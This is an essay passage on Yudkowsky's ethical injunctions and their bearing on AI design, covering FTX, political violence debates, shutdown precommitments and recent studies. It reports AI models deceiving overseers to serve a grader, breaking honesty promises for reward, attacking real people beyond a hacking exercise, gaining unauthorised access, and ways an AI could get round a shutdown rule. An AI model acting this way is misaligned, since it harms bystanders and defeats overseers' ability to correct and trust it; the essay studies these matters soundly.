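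Rules don't entirely avoid the problem, because someone has to interpret them. One commenter had heard shoplifters argue that they weren't really stealing, since the companies exploited their workers and had no right to the goods. Yudkowsky concedes that the answer to "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" isn't automatically yes, and he doubts that he can endorse injunctions that bind a person no matter what that person might know.

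### A high price or a bar?

Yudkowsky's hardest case comes from the Second World War. The Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and three others secretly boarded a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them, but agreed to overlook them when Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The saboteurs sank the ferry, and eighteen people died. Shortly before telling this story, Yudkowsky gave his model injunction, which is that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them. Yet he "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did, even though he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb even if the ferry had got through.

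An injunction that gives way when enough is at stake leaves people open to selling out. In the next post of the sequence, Yudkowsky compares Haukelid with office workers who take bagels from an unattended basket and don't pay for about 11% of them. He suggests that perhaps we should stop telling people never to sell out and instead try to get them to hold out for more than a bagel. He doubts that this would be enough, and offers the Catholic confessional as an example of a real prohibition. A serial killer will talk to a priest only because the priest will never report him, and the priest then has a chance to talk him out of the next murder. If priests made an exception for serial killers, serial killers would stay away. Yudkowsky is reluctant to make an exception even for a visitor who plans to wipe out humanity.

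A reader commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?* (2012) argued that Yudkowsky would break his word to save the world. In this case, the reader said, he would keep it only because keeping his word to a sufficiently rational visitor was the best way to save the world.

How strict a rule should be depends on the reason for having it. Hidden dangers are a strong reason not to break a rule, but a large enough gain outweighs them, as it did when the silverware was worth 10. Corrupted hardware supports a stricter rule, because a corrupted person misjudges the size of the gain, and someone who thinks he is about to save millions has more reason to doubt himself. But if the gain is enormous and real, neither consideration gives a reason to refuse it. The priest in the confessional still has a reason to refuse, because the killer came in relying on his refusal. That reason comes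 from strategic commitment, which "Ethical Inhibitions" barely discusses.

Yudkowsky tries to separate moral questions from ethical ones in the collected replies that end the sequence. He uses "moral" for questions about which outcome is better when the facts are certain, and "ethical" for questions about what to do in the states of knowledge that humans are likely to be in. Suppose that torturing one person would reveal a nuclear bomb hidden in New York. Someone can think that torture leads to the better outcome in that case and still support a complete ban, because the situation almost never arises and a policy of allowing torture has awful side effects. Yudkowsky is also sympathetic to a different arrangement, in which the law always prosecutes torturers and anyone who thinks the stakes are high enough to justify torture must be willing to go to prison.

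Yudkowsky uses "moral" and "ethical" in his own way. A reader of MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Ethics Notes* (2012) noted that philosophers use the words interchangeably, though some writing on professional ethics draws a similar distinction. The distinction explains how Yudkowsky can think both that pushing one person to save five may be right and that humans should follow a rule against it, but it is less help to someone who actually has to decide whether to push.

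### The historical record

Yudkowsky had said he couldn't name a king who took power by lies and assassination and then ruled well. Commenters offered counterexamples. The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, began with the American revolutionaries, who committed treason, started a war that killed thousands and confiscated loyalists' property, and then arguably did better than anyone else of their era at building a just society. He also cited Irish independence, Augustus and Cyrus. He suggested that such cases are hard to recall because Mao is more memorable than a revolutionary who governed quietly, nobody notices a genocide that a coup prevented, and when the winners do something terrible in a good cause, people later stop thinking of it as a transgression.

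Yudkowsky called this a fair point and agreed that moral self-deception can distort the historical evidence. He replied that soldiers, police and spies who kill can at least write down a code and seek public acceptance for it. He said that even the unwritten rules don't let anyone rob a bank to stop global warming, and he asked whether many people had broken those rules and really achieved the greater good.

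This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because a rebel's code tends to become respectable once he wins. Settling the matter would require data on what share of well-meant transgressions did more good than harm, including the failures that history books leave out and the successes that stayed secret. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics had data like that.

### FTX and the arguments of 2026

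The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can with limited resources. Within days of the collapse, several people writing about it on the movement's forum linked to *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. One of them wrote a post declaring fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable. The case fits Yudkowsky's warning well. Customers lost access to their deposits, and charities lost money they had been counting on from Bankman-Fried. But it is a single case, and it became public because it failed. It is also unclear how far Bankman-Fried acted for the sake of charity, and if Yudkowsky is right about corrupted hardware, Bankman-Fried himself may not have known.

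Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, and wants an international ban that states would enforce, by military force if necessary. Some of his opponents say that such beliefs imply support for unlawful violence. His main answer is that unlawful violence wouldn't work. Other companies would carry on without Altman, and a datacentre abroad is as dangerous as one nearby. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. Killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, he writes, however desperate the parent is. He could instead have relied mainly on his 2008 argument, by which anyone who concludes that firebombing a house will save the world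 should distrust the conclusion.

This argument can persuade people who have no scruples, and Yudkowsky says that some readers would find a purely moral reply unconvincing. Its weakness is that it applies only where violence is useless, and several commenters disputed that it is. They cited the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union, and one argued, much as Yvain had, that successful violent movements erase or justify what they did. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones probably don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones probably do. Someone replied that violent groups who succeed can intimidate people into not calling them violent. A person with an injunction against violence could reject it without settling this dispute.

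Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) defends injunctions more directly. He gives two reasons not to assassinate a bad elected leader. The first is that far more people think they can foresee the results than can, so a would-be assassin is probably deceiving himself. The second is that the only stable arrangement is one in which nobody acts on such forecasts, so even a brilliant forecaster should refrain. The second reason applies even to people whose hardware works perfectly, so it doesn't depend on anything in "Ethical Inhibitions".

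Alexander then looks for a general test of which acts are off limits. If people had to act as they would want everyone to act, Ukraine would have to abolish its army. If they only had to avoid being the first to break a working norm, a blogger could spread mild misinformation, since plenty of others already do. He ends up with a rule against anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that keeping it means cooperating while an enemy defects. He applies this rule to a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some support the least irresponsible AI companies, while others want to build a mass movement against AI development. He concludes that neither group is doing anything off limits, but he notices that his reasoning about the companies would also justify taking a job as a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the other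 guards.

A reply on LessWrong, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a bar on supporting an AI company can apply only to someone who believes the company is likely to cause great harm. If a supporter wrongly thinks the company is safe, critics should tell him he is mistaken, not accuse him of breaking a rule. That seems fair as a standard for blaming others, but it protects people less from themselves, because someone with corrupted hardware and a good salary may easily believe that his employer is safe. One commenter objected that rules exist to override people's conclusions across many states of belief, including those in which the rule seems wrong.

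## What follows for the design of AI systems?

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss AI in "Ethical Inhibitions", but he does in the posts around it. His work at the time was partly about how to build what he called a Friendly AI, a machine whose goals would stay good as it became smarter than its makers. Much of his thinking about injunctions dates from seven years earlier, in his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

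### Leaving early for the airport

In that document, an injunction is a rule of thumb that a planner almost always follows, even when the situation seems to call for something else. One example is leaving early for the airport. Missing a flight by five minutes wastes the ticket and the day, which is much worse than waiting an extra five minutes at the airport, and the traveller won't have thought of every possible cause of delay. This is the reasoning behind the black-swan bet, though Yudkowsky was not yet using the term.

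Yudkowsky thought people and AIs would need such rules for different reasons. Someone who decides how much time to allow for a trip while he still wants to finish an email will allow too little, so he does better to decide beforehand. An AI could recheck the reasons for allowing that much time before every trip, because its desires wouldn't grow stronger as the temptation came closer. Calling a rule unconditional strengthens a person's resolve, but in an AI it would only make the rule less sensitive to context. He therefore wasn't proposing to give machines the human feeling of being forbidden.

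*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* also explains human honour in a way that Yudkowsky barely touched on in 2008. People whose principles allow exceptions tend to find one whenever the principle is inconvenient, so selection favours those who place more trust in people whose principles have no exceptions. Holding such principles is a strategic commitment, much like the one in the envelope game.

Yudkowsky was already defending ethical injunctions in 2001, arguing that an AI that violates one is more likely to be wrong than right. It might be wrong because it is stupid or unfinished. For example, he said that an AI should never try to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI predicts that its programmers would panic and rewrite it on learning what it thinks, their panic would probably be justified.

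### The shutdown rule

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can rewrite its own code while its programmers are still adjusting its goals. Suppose they make a mistake, and it ends up wanting to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. It won't want them to correct this, and if it is clever enough, it will realise that hiding its thoughts would help prevent the correction. If the programmers learn that the AI has decided to deceive them, they should therefore suspect that they got its goals wrong.

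Yudkowsky wants the AI to accept the same inference about itself. An AI that knows it is unfinished could adopt the rule of carrying out a controlled shutdown if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is right. It mustn't first work out whether shutting down is a good idea, because it would be judging by its faulty goals and would probably decide to keep running. The earlier, sound version of the AI therefore makes the decision for the later one. This is a precommitment in the full sense, because the AI foresees its own corruption, as Ulysses foresaw the Sirens.

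Some invented numbers show how strong the inference can be. Suppose one unfinished AI in a thousand has badly faulty goals, half of the faulty ones decide to deceive their programmers, and one sound AI in ten thousand does too. The chance that an AI which reaches this decision is faulty is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83

Faults are rare here, but an AI that reaches the decision is still faulty about five times in six. If one sound AI in a hundred also reached it, only about 5% of the AIs that did so would be faulty, and the rule would shut down twenty sound AIs for every faulty one. The rule might still be worthwhile. If a mistaken deception does a hundred times as much harm as a justified one does good, shutting the AI down is better whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%, ignoring any loss from the shutdown itself.

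Yudkowsky hadn't worked out the mathematics that would let an AI keep this rule while modifying itself, and he wrote that "for now it's only a dream." He also said the post was really about human ethics and that he had brought in the AI to make the idea of an injunction starker.

### Could a clever system get round it?

In the collected replies that end the sequence, Yudkowsky added that the injunction shouldn't forbid anyone to reconsider it, and he found the idea of such a rule frightening. An AI should keep the injunction only as long as ordinary reasoning about its own unfinished state supports it. He thought a finished AI would drop every injunction that relied on the programmers knowing better.

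An AI would still need a way to tell that it was finished. In 2001, Yudkowsky noted that a young AI which thinks it is intelligent enough to drop the rule has probably gone wrong. He tentatively proposed an escape clause that would let the AI ignore the rule once its intelligence exceeded the human level by a healthy margin for error. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, wouldn't overestimate its intelligence just because the rule was inconvenient.

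Yudkowsky also thought an injunction makes sense only if the error is simpler to describe than the system that produces it, and if the programmers can directly read what the system represents. They might then recognise that the AI intends to have someone tortured, even if nobody could tell from its actions where they were leading.

One commenter pictured the injunction as a small, fixed program guarding a much cleverer one, which would find ways round it that the designers hadn't anticipated. Yudkowsky replied that there was no second AI inside the first. He thought an intention to bypass the injunction should also be recognisable within the system and could trigger the same shutdown, which needs no intelligence to carry out. He admitted that he didn't yet know how to handle an AI that rewrites itself and leaves the injunction out of the next version. Another commenter objected to the word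 "controlled", since an orderly shutdown relies on software that has just been judged faulty, and preferred to pull the plug.

Yudkowsky's reply works if an agent has to intend to get round a rule in order to do so, but it may not have to. Another LessWrong commenter imagined an assistant that must ask its owner before every large purchase, and is so persuasive that it can always word the request to get a yes. The rule then achieves nothing, even though the assistant always follows it. The commenter later decided this was too pessimistic, because an agent could also use its intelligence to judge whether a plan breaks the spirit of a rule. But then the safeguard depends on the agent's judgement, and Yudkowsky wanted the shutdown to work even when that judgement had failed.

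### Are AIs free of corrupted hardware?

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky claims that power wouldn't corrupt a Friendly AI. He argues that the human tendency to be corrupted is a biological adaptation with its own circuits in the brain, so it wouldn't appear spontaneously in an AI's code.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI doesn't genetically inherit the ambitions of ancestral chieftains. But he was writing about a well-designed AI, and companies train today's language models instead of writing their goals line by line. They first train the models on huge amounts of human writing, which includes many examples of people rationalising. Then they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Like natural selection, this process rewards results regardless of the reasons behind them, so it could produce distortions of its own.

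There is some evidence that it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They tested whether the model aimed to do what its developers wanted or what earned reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually coincide, so to separate them, the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

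| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

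The late version of o3 has more in common with the people in Yudkowsky's account who are honest only out of fear of punishment than with a revolutionary corrupted by power. The revolutionary sincerely believes that he is serving the people, whereas o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought honesty would score well, and an observer who saw only those cases might have thought it had a conscience. As Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing makes such a model follow its developers' intentions when no grader is present. It would then be like the silverware thief when nobody is watching, but without the inhibition against stealing.

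The study also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's condition that programmers can read what the system represents. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. A trigger that checks written reasoning for the thought "I should deceive my programmers" could miss a model that never writes it down. Researchers can recover some unspoken reasoning from a model's internal activity, but this gives them much less than the direct access Yudkowsky assumed.

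### Knowledge without inhibition?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

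Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

This looks like knowledge without inhibition. The model can recognise the harm, as Yudkowsky's sociopaths can recognise what their tribe punishes, but recognising it doesn't stop the model from acting. The comparison is only about what controls the model's behaviour. It doesn't require the model to feel anything, or to lack a feeling that people have.

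Alternatively, Mythos 5 might have had something like an inhibition against harming people and argued its way past it by deciding that nobody was there, which would make it closer to the shoplifter who says he isn't really stealing. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that while it was attacking, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. The targets in the reruns were simulated, but it had reasoned the same way about real people in July.

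The model attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Correcting the false belief should have reduced the attacks if that belief were the whole explanation, so this result favours the first explanation. It is not decisive, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had a better excuse here, because the evaluators had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Even so, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. The models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and their reasoning was biased, in that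 they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Such cases seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, although in many of them the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

The models' biased reasoning is a problem for what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, though none of these researchers set out to test it. The models misjudged a question of fact in the direction that let them carry on with the task. His escape clause from 2001 is safe only if an AI doesn't show this bias when it judges its own maturity. A well-designed AI might still be free of the bias, as he claimed, but we can't assume that an AI is free of it just because it never evolved.

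Making models more capable hasn't reliably removed the problem either. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, though they also said more often that they were being tested. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Rules in present designs

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants the model to have. It includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties and never taking part in an attempt to disempower humanity. Claude isn't supposed to weigh these constraints against other considerations. If it meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument of its own, it may acknowledge that the argument is interesting but should still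 refuse. Anthropic accepts that a constraint might occasionally be wrong, but thinks a fixed response is still better where the stakes are high enough or the exceptions rare enough.

The constraints in Anthropic's constitution for Claude are very close to ethical injunctions, and the grounds given for them resemble the ones Yudkowsky gave in 2001. Anthropic doesn't cite him in the constitution, so the comparison is not its own. One difference is that Claude is supposed to decline and carry on working, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would shut down. Another is that Anthropic tries to instil the constraints through training, so they depend on the same network whose reasoning they are meant to restrain.

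OpenAI dealt with part of the problem differently in a 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI told models not to adopt goals beyond those implied by their instructions, such as evading shutdown or acting as an enforcer of morality. A model that complied would never consider whether to rob a bank for the greater good, because it wouldn't pursue the greater good on its own initiative. But that rule alone wouldn't prevent a model from carrying out an assigned task recklessly, as Mythos 5 did.

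Rules can also be dangerous in themselves. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could follow a respectable deontological theory and still threaten humanity. Many such theories treat causing harm as much worse than failing to provide a benefit. Creating a person causes all the pain in that person's life, so an AI with this morality might conclude that having children is wrong. If it then believed people would use it to help settle the galaxy, it might expect to commit an enormous number of wrongs. If its theory also required it to minimise its own future violations, it could decide to disable the roughly 10 billion people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ others.

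D'Alessandro doesn't think adding absolute prohibitions on top is an easy remedy. If the AI is forbidden to do anything that has any chance of causing serious harm, it can't do anything at all. If it may act whenever the chance is below some threshold, it still needs a way to choose between two forbidden options, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

Yudkowsky's injunctions avoid some of this because they are narrow rules against particular acts. In the collected replies, he warns against giving an AI an injunction to prevent the destruction of the world, because the AI would then have to do anything it thought would prevent that. Anthropic takes the same precaution with Claude's hard constraints, which limit what Claude does and don't give it a goal to promote, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Claude is supposed to keep to them even if it expects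 Anthropic to retrain it later to break them, which rules out the pre-emptive strike in D'Alessandro's example. Shutdown isn't always harmless, since an AI that runs a hospital or a power grid can hurt people by stopping.

Anthropic deals with the problem of risk by applying the hard constraints only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. This lets Claude act without worrying about every remote possibility of harm. But such a constraint depends on what the model believes, so it may not apply when the model has wrongly convinced itself that its victims aren't real.
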